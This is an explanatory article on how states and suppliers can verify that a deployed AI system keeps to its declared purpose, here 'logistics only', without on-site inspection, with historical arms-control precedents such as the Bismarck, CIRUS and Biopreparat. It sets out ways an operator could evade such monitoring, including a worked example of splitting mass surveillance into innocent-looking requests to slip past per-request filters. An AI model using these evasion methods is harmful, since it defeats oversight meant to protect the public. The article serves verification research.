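# Verifying the declared purposes and limits of deployed AI systems without inspection

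## What does it mean to verify an AI system's purpose without inspection?

Verification, in arms control and in the regulation of technology, means finding out whether another party keeps to what it has said or promised. For artificial intelligence (AI), the promise may concern how a company trained a system, how much computing power it owns, or what an organisation uses a system for. For example, a state might run a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, in a closed military data centre. The state says that the model does only logistics (planning convoys, forecasting demand for fuel and spare parts, and scheduling repairs) and never selects targets. A neighbouring state has good reason to check this, but it cannot send anyone into the building or see the model, the data or the logs.

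The state that runs the model is the operator, and the neighbour is the verifier. (Much of the literature calls the operator the "Prover", a term that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows from computer security.) The declared purpose is what the operator says the system is for, here logistics. A use restriction is a stated limit on what anyone may use the system for, here the ban on selecting targets. A declaration is the operator's statement, without proof, about its systems and their use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the operator states what work its chips run, and the verifier does not trust the statement and has to check it. Inspection means an outsider's access to the site, or to the model, data or logs in readable form.

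The declared purpose and the use restriction are separate claims. A thousand genuine convoy plans would be some evidence that the model does logistics, but almost no evidence that it isn't also used to pick targets, since a model that plans convoys all day could still pick targets for ten minutes at night.

Operators who have done nothing wrong can still have security reasons to refuse inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who visit a military base to look at nuclear weapons also learn about the host's capabilities and weak points. The logs of a military logistics model would be about as revealing, since they would show where units are and which supplies are running low.

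Research on this problem in AI dates from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, which defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and arguments. The field grew slowly at first, and Baker and colleagues found only a handful of papers on verifying the most advanced AI between 2023 and 2025. By November 2026 it had hardware pilots, such as those the engineering firm Amodo describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, and laboratory measurements, such as Kimpson's. Chinese and Western researchers had also written a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) by Shih, Song and colleagues.

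Brundage and colleagues chose a modest definition of verification. They distinguish it from formal verification, which seeks a mathematical proof, and expect most claims about AI to end up more or less likely rather than certain.

Questions about use come up mainly in three settings. The first is between rival states, as in the logistics case. No higher authority can force them to comply, and a state that discovers a breach has to respond by itself. The second is between a supplier, the company that built the model, and its customer. The supplier forbids certain uses by contract and then has to find out whether the customer obeys, sometimes when the customer runs the model on its own machines. The third is between an operator, such as a hospital or a police force, and the public. The public wants to know whether the operator uses the system only as announced, but usually has fewer means of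 finding out than a state or a supplier does.

### Two degrees of "no inspection"

In the strict sense of "no inspection", nothing that belongs to outsiders enters the site. The verifier relies on the declaration, what it can see from a distance, and whatever the operator chooses to send out, which can include technical evidence as well as documents. Some recent chips contain a trusted execution environment, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as an isolated area that protects code and data even from the hardware's owner. Such a chip can produce evidence of what software is inside it.

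Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods, such as satellites and intelligence services, cannot reliably verify compliance with rules on AI. These methods can give a broad picture of a rival state's investment in computing and power supply, but not detailed knowledge of what it computes. So even the strict case, in which the operator lets nobody in, still depends on some cooperation from the operator.

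In the looser sense, outsiders may install sealed devices at the site, but no outsider reads the model, the data or the logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits on the links between a data centre and the outside world and computes a short fingerprint of each piece of traffic. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, and the operator can watch the line to make sure nothing else is sent. Later the verifier picks some fingerprints and challenges the operator to produce the matching data. The data go to a separate secure facility, where software checks them without showing them to the verifier.

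The arrangement works only if someone physically monitors the building to make sure no hidden cable or transmitter bypasses the device, and a military operator might well regard that as inspection. Cankaya and colleagues also do not address which work counts as permitted or whether the operator has other computers elsewhere.

### Five claims, roughly from easier to harder

Harack and colleagues exclude agreements about intent from their study because, they write, declarations of intent are "not verifiable claims". "This model is for logistics" sounds much like a declaration of intent. A verifier can test it only after someone has translated it into claims with observable consequences, and Shih and colleagues devote part of their paper to that kind of translation.

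Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has a copy can run and alter the model. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. It changes if the file changes but does not reveal the file's contents, so an operator can publish a hash of its weights and keep the weights secret. A digital signature is a code that a person or a chip adds to a message with a secret key and that others can check with a matching public key. It shows where the message came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true.

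The state's sentence about logistics contains at least five claims:

1. Which model runs. A chip can sign a statement that it is running the file with a certain hash. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI in use, rates this kind of evidence as feasible in the near term, because the hardware exists and the remaining work is to build it into the services that people use. At present even the paying customers of a cloud service have no guarantee that the intended model produced their answers, as *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) points out. For the neighbouring state a matching hash means only that today's model is the same as yesterday's. It says nothing about what the model can do unless someone has tested that very file.

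2. How the operator has configured it. The same weights can do very different jobs. An operator gives the model standing instructions, connects it to some databases and not to others, and may add filters that block certain requests. A model with access to stock lists and road maps is in a poor position to choose targets; connect it to reconnaissance reports and that changes. A signed statement can cover these settings too, but someone must first have judged which settings are harmless.

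3. What goes in and what comes out. An inference is a computation, so a verifier can check a record of one by repeating it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) treats each record as a claim of the form f(x) = y, where x is the input, f the computation and y the output. The verifier re-runs it on its own hardware, or the operator supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that the result is correct without revealing the input. In the logistics case the operator would hardly hand over its weights and prompts for a re-run, so only such a proof or a secure facility acceptable to both sides would do. And a match shows only that the record is genuine. Whether the record concerns fuel or targets is a matter of reading it, and since no outsider may read it, software has to.

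4. What people do with the answers. Suppose an officer asks the model which bridges beyond the border could carry heavy supply trucks. The answer helps to plan a convoy. It is also a list of bridges worth destroying, and no measurement of the machine can tell the two uses apart. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* includes among the things one could verify whether a system serves a particular sector, such as health care, finance or the military, but offers no method specific to that question. Even a reliable answer to it would be too coarse here, since logistics and targeting are both military.

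5. That no other system does the forbidden work. This is the coverage claim. Harack and colleagues note how lopsided the burden of proof is: a state can show that it has a capability by using it, whereas showing that it lacks one takes a great deal of evidence of various kinds. They see a partial remedy in the fact that chips are physical and finite in number. The more of the known chips an operator can fully account for, the fewer remain for hidden work, though secret chip production would spoil the count.

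This order is approximate. The last two claims might switch places for the very largest systems, because a huge data centre is harder to hide than a conversation between two officers.

### Declared and undeclared systems

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task differently, into checking the uses that an operator has declared and ruling out uses that it has not. Each half has two parts, which they label 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B. In the logistics case the four parts look like this:

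| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|
| 1A: the declaration is accurate | The recorded prompts and outputs really came from the declared model |
| 1B: the declared use is compliant | Those prompts and outputs concern logistics, and none of them selects a target |
| 2A: the declared site does nothing else | No spare capacity in the data centre runs work that the records omit |
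| 2B: no undeclared site exists | No other collection of chips does the targeting |

1A and 1B are easy to confuse. An operator can lie about what its machines did, or it can report truthfully and hope that nobody notices the breach in the report. *Beyond Training* makes a related distinction between monitoring, which gives a regulator a report of what happened, and verification, which establishes that the report is true. 1B also requires a rule precise enough for software to apply. Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate and unsolved problem. For example, it is not obvious whether ranking enemy depots by size counts as "selecting a target".

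The division also matters because a cheating operator will choose the part where it is least likely to get caught, so the verifier's overall chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detecting cheating in the weakest part. If a verifier would detect false records nine times in ten but a secret second site only one time in ten, a sensible cheat will build the second site, and thorough checks on the records will not stop it.

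Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. That is a serious gap for the logistics case, since target selection may need far less computing. But they think chip security features and taps on network cables might also cover small deployments of the most advanced models, by showing that copies of the weights never leave monitored chips. This would help against a secret copy of the logistics model, but not against a different, smaller model built for targeting from the start.

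The table doesn't cover what officers do with an answer. Baker and colleagues consider only rules about models, data and code, not decisions that a person makes after reading a screen. So even if the scheme succeeded completely, the bridge problem could remain unchanged.

### What a declaration is worth

Most evidence in this field is partial, and a verifier needs some way to say how much a piece of it should count. The likelihood ratio is the standard tool. It measures how much more probable the evidence is if the operator is honest than if it is cheating:

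likelihood ratio = P(evidence if honest) ÷ P(evidence if cheating)

The verifier updates its odds that the operator is honest by multiplying them by this ratio. An honest operator whose model does only logistics will declare "logistics only", and so will an operator that secretly uses its model to select targets, because any other statement would give it away. Both are almost certain to make this declaration, so the ratio is about 1. A verifier that thought the odds were even beforehand should therefore still think them even if the declaration is its only new evidence.

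Suppose an honest operator would pass a test nine times in ten and a cheating one three times in ten (the numbers are invented). The ratio is 3, so a pass would move even odds to three to one, or a 75 per cent chance of honesty. Results from several such tests cannot simply be added together, particularly if one trick defeats them all. The important number is how often a cheat would pass, which depends on the sort of cheat the verifier has in mind. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* assumes a "covert adversary", one who exploits every gap and complies only where detection is likely. Against such an adversary, even impressive evidence has a ratio of 1 if it can be faked without effort or risk.

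A declaration can still be useful as a starting point for verification. Harack and colleagues observe that verification tends to start from declarations because they are limited in number and make concrete claims about the world, and other evidence can then expose what they omit or get wrong. This works only if the claims are concrete. Brundage and colleagues complained in 2020 that claims about AI were often too vague to assess, and "logistics only" has the same fault. A state that gives its neighbour its model's hash and the number of chips the model runs on has made claims that later evidence could disprove.

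## Why is purpose harder to verify than possession?

A neighbouring state has some hope of testing a claim about possession, such as a count of chips, from outside, because large numbers of chips need large buildings and a lot of power and cooling. To test a claim about purpose, such as "logistics only", someone has to get close to the work the system does, which the operator wants to prevent.

### When no amount of access will do

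In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom limit their weapons even when limits would leave both better off. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot explain this alone, because a state with nothing to hide could let its rival inspect. In their view, such a state refuses because of the transparency–security trade-off, the risk that inspectors also learn how to attack the site they visit.

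A workable deal has to meet two requirements at once. Monitoring must be informative enough that cheating does not pay, and harmless enough that the verifier would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. In their model, leaving out a discount factor for future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a cheat obtains the forbidden capability in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance that an exposed cheat loses, G is what the capability is worth to the cheat, and k is the cost of trying.

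In an invented example with λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 7, and the condition holds only if τ is at least 62.5 per cent. Suppose satellites and spies give the verifier a τ of 30 per cent. Inspectors could raise that figure, but beyond 50 per cent they would learn so much about the base that the verifier would be tempted to attack it. No level of τ meets both limits, so the deal fails even though both states would gain from it. If the capability were worth less, say G = 30, any level from 37.5 to 50 per cent would do.

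The model assumes that successful cheating becomes known at once, because a newly armed state wants its rivals to know. That seems doubtful for AI, since a state could secretly use an AI system to pick targets or watch dissidents for years. If only monitoring can expose the cheating, the term in brackets shrinks to τ, and in the first example the verifier needs 70 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the programmes also ran his bodyguards. Inspections could therefore have exposed him to danger while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Because the innocent may also refuse inspection,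 a refusal is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks.

The upper limit can change, though. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but later concluded that they could not accept these themselves. They then devised a sensor for one factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

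Purpose makes the trade-off worse because it is harder to judge from outside and because inspecting for it reveals more, as the treaties between the world wars illustrate. The great powers limited their large warships without any inspections, since spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship for years. They never agreed on limits for aircraft. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors would have had to go inside to tell which it was preparing to make, and there they would also have seen how low Britain's stocks of war material had become.

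### Silos, fermenters and data centres

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain this pattern with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how a state develops and deploys it, and how fast the state can convert a civilian system into a military one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Low distinguishability means the verifier needs more access, and high integration makes the same access more dangerous because it exposes more information unrelated to the agreement. When a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" with almost no agreements.

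The purpose of a missile silo is relatively easy to verify. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Neither had many other uses. Purpose is much harder to verify in biotechnology, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

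The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons come closest to the AI problem because they involved a dispute over a declared purpose. In 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans replied that the Shuttle would never be used as a weapon. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the Americans struggled to devise any way for the Soviets to verify this.

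AI was not among the technologies that Vaynman and Volpe coded, but in their conclusion they expect it to fall in the dead zone. It helps to place its parts separately (the placing of the three AI rows is partly a matter of judgement):

| Technology | Can an outsider tell forbidden from permitted use? | How integrated is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, 1970s | Yes, from above | Little |
| Biotechnology | Hardly | Deeply, in civilian industry |
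| AI data centres | Size to some extent, use hardly | Deeply; one site may serve many customers |
| General-purpose models | Hardly | Very deeply, in offices and armies alike |
| AI in weapons | The weapon often, its software hardly | Increasingly, across armed forces |

Daley writes that large computing clusters sit "uneasily between the cases" of silos and biotechnology, because they are conspicuous industrial plants but the same chips may serve research, commercial products and military programmes. Smaller clusters may also be harder to spot. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that outsiders could detect a hidden facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. But that figure rests on a single analysis, which did not establish how small a detectable facility could be, and researchers have done little work on active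 concealment.

With weapons, the object may be easy to recognise while the role of its software is not. A missile looks like a missile whether its AI only steers or also chooses what to hit. (Drones lack even the first advantage, and Vaynman and Volpe put them in the dead zone.)

### Why an AI system's purpose is hard to read

*The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes AI as an information technology whose use is not transparent to a bystander. Arms control, by contrast, has historically relied on tests, quantities or uses that others could see. Four features of AI explain much of the difficulty.

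Confirming that someone has a model doesn't show what they use it for, because the same weights can serve permitted and forbidden tasks. The purpose is also hard to infer from the chips. Harack and colleagues note that classifying the work reliably is very hard even with substantial data on how the hardware is being used, and even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

An operator can also change what a model does minutes after a check, by giving it new instructions or connecting it to a new database. Battleships took years to build, so occasional checks were enough for them. Suppose the logistics model picks targets for ten minutes a day. One check at a random moment would have about a 0.7 per cent chance of catching it, and a hundred would have about a 50 per cent chance, provided that the operator never anticipated one. Occasional checks would therefore have to become nearly continuous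 monitoring, the arrangement a military operator would like least.

Model weights are data, so they can also be copied without leaving a mark on the original. A state that destroys a missile in front of witnesses has one fewer missile, but deleting a file doesn't prove that no other copies exist. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show that data have not been copied.

The fourth feature is the hardest to deal with: a forbidden project can consist of requests that each look innocent. Suppose an interior ministry declares that its model is an office assistant for transport planning and correspondence, and accepts a ban on mass surveillance. Over a month, staff in several offices send it these requests:

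1. Correct the spelling in this list of 300,000 names and remove the duplicates.
2. List the travel cards that left the network at Market Square between five and seven on these four evenings.
3. Match the card numbers in this table to the names in that one.
4. Translate these public posts and label each with its topic and its author's name.
5. Combine the tables by name, sort them by number of visits, and draft an appointment letter to the first 500 people.

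Transport planners need figures like those in the second request to decide on extra trains, and a refunds office might well send the third. The other requests are clerical work. But there were demonstrations in Market Square on those four evenings. Without using the word "protest" in any request, the ministry has obtained the names and opinions of the 500 most regular demonstrators, along with letters summoning them.

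A filter that judges one request at a time would correctly pass all five, because honest offices send such requests every day and each has a likelihood ratio near 1. The requests are incriminating only when connected, and to connect them a verifier needs a long record that links requests across offices, as well as a calendar of demonstrations. That record would contain the names, journeys and opinions of many people, and so would be much the same file that the ban was meant to prevent. If the ministry does the matching in an ordinary database, the model's logs will not contain the decisive step.

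Sampling doesn't solve this either. Harack and colleagues think that if an operator split one large training run into a thousand small jobs, randomly testing those jobs would be enough to catch a major evasion. That is plausible for training, presumably because each job would still look like training, but a small piece of the surveillance project looks like office work.

### The burden of proving a negative

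"Only logistics" is a negative claim, since it means that the model does nothing else. Negative claims are harder to prove because, as Harack and colleagues explain, an operator can show declared objects, sites and people one by one, but undeclared ones are hypothetical, so there is nothing to show. A state can give a credible account of what one research team does, but it can hardly demonstrate that no other team is doing something different. It can also point to its laws and prosecutions, but these don't prove that it isn't secretly breaking those laws itself.

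One remedy is to list every possibility and rule out each one. Another is to search independently for whatever the declarations omit. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has done this with help from its members' intelligence services. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the satellite images and documents those services supplied on Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

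Scholars disagree about how much an exhaustive search can prove. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that inspections could not prove that Iraq had given up its weapons. Coe and Vaynman respond that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible facility in Iraq continuously, and that the Iraq Survey Group managed a search of that kind at modest cost after the invasion. They seem to be right about Iraq, but the search was feasible because a country has a finite number of buildings. An operator can account for its chips for the same reason, but a model has no finite set of possible uses, so nobody can list all the uses that a verifier would have to rule out.

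### Where agreement looks possible

On this theory, limits on things that outsiders can count, such as very large data centres, have the best prospects. Limits that a narrow instrument can check, as the INF sensor did, come next. A rule about what a military does with a general-purpose model has the worst prospects.

The historical record fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory reasonably well. They examined 29 cases covering 24 technologies. Five fell in the dead zone, and the only agreement among them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Nuclear technology has few uses, but its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. It got intrusive inspections, as they would expect.

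The theory is weaker for intermediate cases. Of the six technologies that were hard to distinguish but little integrated, three produced agreements and three did not. Vaynman and Volpe count none of the failures against their theory, which predicts only "modest" prospects for such cases and is therefore hard to refute. The causes of agreements are also hard to separate. Coe and Vaynman credit the 1972 missile agreement to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe credit it largely to missile silos. Both probably mattered, since a silo's distinctive features help only if the other side can see them.

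Politics can matter more than either variable. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification becomes relevant only once both sides are seriously open to a deal. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book, uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval can make arms control possible. In the INF case, Soviet leaders came to accept inspections largely because they decided that their generals had been protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence rather than military strength. Leaders act on the trade-off as they perceive it, so it is difficult to predict when it will be too severe.

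For AI, the main dispute is over what new technology makes possible. Harack and colleagues object that Vaynman and Volpe reached their pessimistic conclusion without considering methods that check data while keeping it secret. They expect that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after a few years of serious work, but they are much less hopeful about mobile weapons. Daley asks for monitoring that separates the finding on compliance from all other information and lets the inspected state confirm what information left the building. He calls it a conjecture that this can work for the largest AI clusters against a hostile state, and he warns that better analysis of monitoring data can itself make states more reluctant to supply that data.

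Harack and colleagues make a good case that if software can examine a log that no outsider reads, access becomes less dangerous and more monitoring becomes possible. But the software still has to recognise a forbidden use, and the five requests above would be as hard for it to classify as for a human reader. Secret checking therefore helps much more with integration than with distinguishability.

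Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing a technology in the dead zone regulate behaviour that others can observe, and accept that they will learn of a violation only after the damage is done. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers of the 1920s could instead have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have removed the need to tell a lorry from a troop carrier. The equivalent for the logistics model might be a promise to keep every large model out of the headquarters where officers choose targets. Verifiers would then have to check for possession rather than purpose, but the officers there would have to plan their convoys without the model.

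## What happened when states relied on assurances nobody could check?

Since the 1930s, governments have several times accepted another state's promise even though they might not discover a breach until it was too late. Opened archives and participants' accounts now show how often the other side kept its word. The promises below concern the weight of a ship, the use of a reactor, the purpose of laboratories, the fate of several thousand warheads and the coordinates in a missile's guidance computer.

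### The battleship Bismarck

Between the wars, the main naval powers agreed to build no battleship with a "standard" displacement (its weight when ready for sea but without fuel) of more than 35,000 tons. Germany accepted a limit on the size of its whole fleet in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935, and the limit on single ships two years later. It declared the Bismarck, begun in July 1936, at 35,000 tons. The finished ship displaced about 41,000 tons, 17 per cent over the limit.

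No foreign inspector measured her, but she was no secret either. Germany launched her in public in February 1939, and anyone with a good photograph could estimate her length and breadth. Weight is harder to see. A floating ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside, so

weight = length × breadth × draught × block coefficient × density of seawater

The draught is the depth of the hull below the waterline. The block coefficient is the share of the surrounding box that the hull fills, here about a half. On a hull 242 metres long and 36 metres wide, one metre of draught accounts for roughly 6,000 tonnes, which is the entire excess. A British observer could have measured every visible dimension correctly and still missed the violation, because the ship sat only a metre deeper than her declared weight implied, and fuel and stores could change her draught by more than that.

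The declared figures described an oddly broad and shallow ship. Some British naval planners concluded that Germany had designed her for the Baltic, and so for use against the Soviet Union. It seems to have been easier to find an innocent reason for the figures than to call them false. Britain meanwhile designed its own King George V class to the limit, with 14-inch guns against the Bismarck's 15-inch ones. (Italy cheated too. Its Littorio class, also nominally of 35,000 tons, exceeded 40,000.)

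Hitler renounced the naval agreement in April 1939, sixteen months before the Bismarck entered service, so Germany's false declaration of the ship's weight had to go undetected only while the ship was being built. The Allies got conclusive proof from captured German records. The naval treaties relied on spies and newspapers, from which Britain could learn how many battleships Germany had, but not how much they weighed.

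### The CIRUS reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and gave the United States a similar assurance about the heavy water. There were no international inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not yet exist when Canada and India signed, and it never applied safeguards to the reactor.

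The CIRUS reactor started up at Trombay, near Mumbai, in July 1960, and India hid very little about it. A reactor of this type makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so CIRUS could make about ten kilograms a year by running at 40 megawatts for 250 days. India's first nuclear device used about six kilograms. In the mid-1960s India also publicly opened a plant at Trombay to separate plutonium from spent fuel. Any competent foreign government could work out that India would soon be able to build a bomb.

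The United States and Canada both told India how they read its promise of peaceful use. American officials warned in 1970 that a nuclear explosion would not count as a peaceful use of American heavy water. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, wrote to Indira Gandhi that an explosion would make Canada reconsider its nuclear cooperation. She replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements for a hypothetical case.

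On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase sounded less absurd then than it does now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both used nuclear charges to dig craters and stimulate gas wells, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains an article on sharing the benefits of such explosions. A charge for digging a harbour and a bomb can be physically the same object, so no measurement could have settled whether India had broken its promise.

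Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten the conditions of sale. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the team behind the test, said publicly that the device had been a bomb.

Better monitoring would have changed little. Canada and India disagreed about what "peaceful" meant, and they had left the word undefined in 1956, when Canada could still have withheld the reactor. The phrase "selecting a target" could cause the same problem for the state with the logistics model, whose officers could openly rank bridges and maintain that they were only planning routes.

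### A ban on a purpose

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the closest of these precedents to a rule about the use of AI, because whether a state may hold a biological agent depends on the purpose. A state may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it may not keep types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

The convention came into force in 1975 with no system of verification. Members promised to consult one another about problems, and a member that suspected a breach could ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union could veto any investigation, so this offered little protection against a Soviet breach. Stronger terms could not be obtained in 1972, when Soviet governments still refused on-site inspection in arms control generally. In the talks that led to the 1963 test ban, they had refused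 to allow more than a token number of visits.

The two superpowers came to the convention with different interests. President Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little for a country with nuclear ones. Some Soviet officials apparently thought his announcement was a trick. Around the time the convention was being ratified, the Soviet government greatly enlarged its own programme and created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for pharmaceuticals and microbiology.

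Biopreparat was a good cover because its institutes did make vaccines and other civilian products. Some also worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons, and several factories were ready to switch to weapons production if war threatened. Ken Alibek, its deputy director, who left for the United States in 1992, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people. Satellite photographs of the buildings could not establish what they were for, because vaccine plants also use fermenters and animal houses.

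### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals with a military microbiology laboratory. When reports reached the West, American officials suspected that the laboratory had released spores into the air. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, sold outside the state shops.

The Soviet account was believable, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in that region and people do catch it from meat. Soviet doctors repeated the explanation to American scientists on a visit in 1988, and several of the Americans, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought it plausible. As long as outsiders did not know who had died and where, the likelihood ratio for a cluster of anthrax deaths near a laboratory counted against the Soviet account, but much less strongly than the American government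 claimed.

That information did exist. The KGB had removed hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. These showed damage to the lymph nodes in the chest, which suggests that the victims had breathed in the spores rather than eaten them. In 1992, Meselson led a team to the city. They interviewed families and mapped where each victim had been during the day on Monday, 2 April. Most had been inside a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the military laboratory. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, and the wind that day had blown from the north.

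Bad meat was unlikely to produce victims along the direction of the wind, so the pattern on the map was far more probable if the cause was an airborne release. The map came thirteen years after the deaths, when the city had opened to foreigners.

### Defection, admission and the failed visits

Western governments learned of Biopreparat in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Until then their intelligence services had seriously underestimated the programme. American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 a joint team of their specialists visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied everything.

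In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted to President George Bush that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed, and in April he banned further offensive work by decree. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In its official declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention that year, Russia dated the offensive programme from 1946 to March 1992. The Soviet Union and then Russia had therefore been in breach of the convention for its first seventeen years in force.

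Russia, the United States and Britain agreed that September on a programme of mutual visits, known as the trilateral process. It was to begin with non-military sites and move on to military ones. Western specialists saw several Biopreparat plants in 1993 and 1994, and Russian specialists went to American and British sites, including pharmaceutical plants owned by Pfizer. The three governments then failed to agree on terms for visiting the military laboratories, and the visits stopped. No Western team inspected the Sverdlovsk laboratory or its sister institutes at Kirov and Sergiev Posad.

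Russia's 1992 admission revealed more than any inspection had, but outsiders never confirmed that the admitted programme had ended. Since 2021 the US State Department has judged that Russia maintains an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Twenty-one measures and no protocol

Meanwhile, the convention's members tried to add the verification it lacked. In 1991 they set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible measures on purely technical grounds. Over four sessions in 1992 and 1993, the group assessed 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, reviews of scientific publications, interviews, sampling and medical examinations. More than half did not require entry to the suspect site. For each measure the experts asked, among other things, whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost and what commercial secrets it would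 expose.

They found that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but concluded that some measures, particularly in combination, would make the convention more effective. For instance, a collection of published papers may show that a laboratory's staff have stopped publishing on a subject, which could be due to a secret programme, a patent application or a lack of results. The laboratory's equipment purchase records would help narrow down the explanation.

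Negotiations on a binding protocol ran from 1995 to 2001. The chairman's 210-page final draft provided for declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspicious ones, all under a new international organisation. In July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the approach behind it, arguing that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of its biodefence programme and American companies at risk. The talks required consensus, so one refusal was enough to end them. CBW Events, a reporting service on the diplomacy of chemical and biological weapons, notes that several delegations wanted to continue and could have done so under a different decision rule.

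Members instead submit annual returns, a voluntary confidence-building measure they created in 1986 to reduce suspicion. Each state reports on its high-security laboratories, biodefence work, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and any past weapons programmes. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 member states (57 per cent) had sent in their returns, according to a background paper that the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the convention's secretariat, prepared for a UN conference that year. The record was 113 returns, which CBW Events dates to 2024. It counts 106 for 2023.

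These figures are an improvement. Shearer, Potter and colleagues report in *BWC confidence building measures* that participation never rose above half of the membership until 2021. They also doubt that the returns are complete and accurate, and note that few people analyse them and many are closed to the public. The unit that collects the returns has a staff of four.

Even full participation would be weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union submitted returns in the late 1980s while Biopreparat was working on biological weapons. Like any unverified declaration, a return is useful only if it gives concrete details, such as a laboratory's floor area, that a defector's account or a purchase record can later contradict.

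Members resumed talks on verification in 2023, in a working group that must report to a review conference in 2027. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that delegates set aside three days in December but could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and held their final meeting on the opening day.

By the end of August 2026 delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the working group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But agreement on each part lapses if the report as a whole fails, and any one state can block it. The passages on verification mostly set out what a further working group might discuss, and delegations still disagreed on whether that group's results could ever be legally binding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's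 *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another deep dispute over transfer controls, the rules on who may export biological materials to whom. The last five days of negotiation are due to begin on 7 December 2026.

### Would inspectors have caught Biopreparat?

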